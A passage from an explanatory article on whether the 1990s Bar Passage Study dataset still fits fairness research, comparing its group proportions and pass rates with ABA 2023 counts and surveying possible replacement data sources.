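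But today's proportions are different. The next table repeats two earlier calculations with the ABA's 2023 counts, leaving out people of unknown race and non-resident students.

| | BPS, first-time | ABA, first-time 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of predicting that everyone passes | 88.6% | 79.5% |
| Non-white share of examinees | 16.5% | 33.0% |
| Gap between white and non-white pass rates | 20.1 points | 15.1 points |
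| Least accuracy a perfect predictor loses at parity | 3.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Black share of the non-white group | 36% | 22% |

The gap in pass rates is a quarter smaller than in the BPS, but the non-white share of examinees has doubled, so a perfect predictor would lose about 1.5 times as much accuracy under parity as it would on the BPS. A method that appeared to lose almost no accuracy on the BPS could therefore lose more now. The makeup of the merged "non-white" category has also changed, and Hispanic examinees are now its largest group (41 percent).

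Pass probabilities estimated from the BPS do not carry over to recent examinees. A model that assigned each examinee their group's first-time pass rate in the BPS would have overestimated the 2023 rate by about 7 percentage points for white examinees and 3 for Black examinees. In 2024, it would have overestimated the rate for white examinees by 5 points and underestimated the rate for Black examinees by nearly 4. A model that was calibrated for both groups in the 1990s could therefore be too high for one group and too low for the other today.

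Weights on individual features also need new estimates, except perhaps the strong weight on law school grades. Policy claims most need new data, because most law schools in the early 1990s considered race in admissions in ways the Supreme Court has since prohibited.

### Is there a newer dataset?

No newer public dataset can replace the BPS. The American Bar Association's *Bar Passage Data by Race, Ethnicity, and Gender* (2024) gives first-time and two-year pass rates for groups. Researchers can use these rates to check a model's averages, but not to train a model to predict individual results. NCBE's public tables report figures by jurisdiction, not by individual. The newer application files that researchers also call "law school" data contain no bar results.

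AccessLex has come closest, because its two studies combined individual records from dozens of schools. It also offers to help schools analyse their own students' results, according to its *Bar Exam Success Analyses Overview*. The records behind this work do not appear to be public.

Even the ABA's figures by race may not last. Law360's *ABA Eyes Nixing School DEI Standards To Sway Trump Admin* reports that the association is preparing to drop the first of several diversity-related standards in the hope of staying an accreditor. If it lost that role, schools might no longer have to send it their bar results.

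In the meantime, researchers could reweight the BPS so that each group's size and pass rate match the ABA's counts, then check whether a method still performs well. This would test how the method handles a different balance of groups, but the relationships between features and results would still be those of the class of 1991. Someone who only wants to compare algorithms could use newer data on another subject, such as the US Census Bureau's annual household survey. Anyone assembling a new bar file over the next few years should record which exam each person took and the passing score that applied, because a single "pass" column would mix two exams and several standards.
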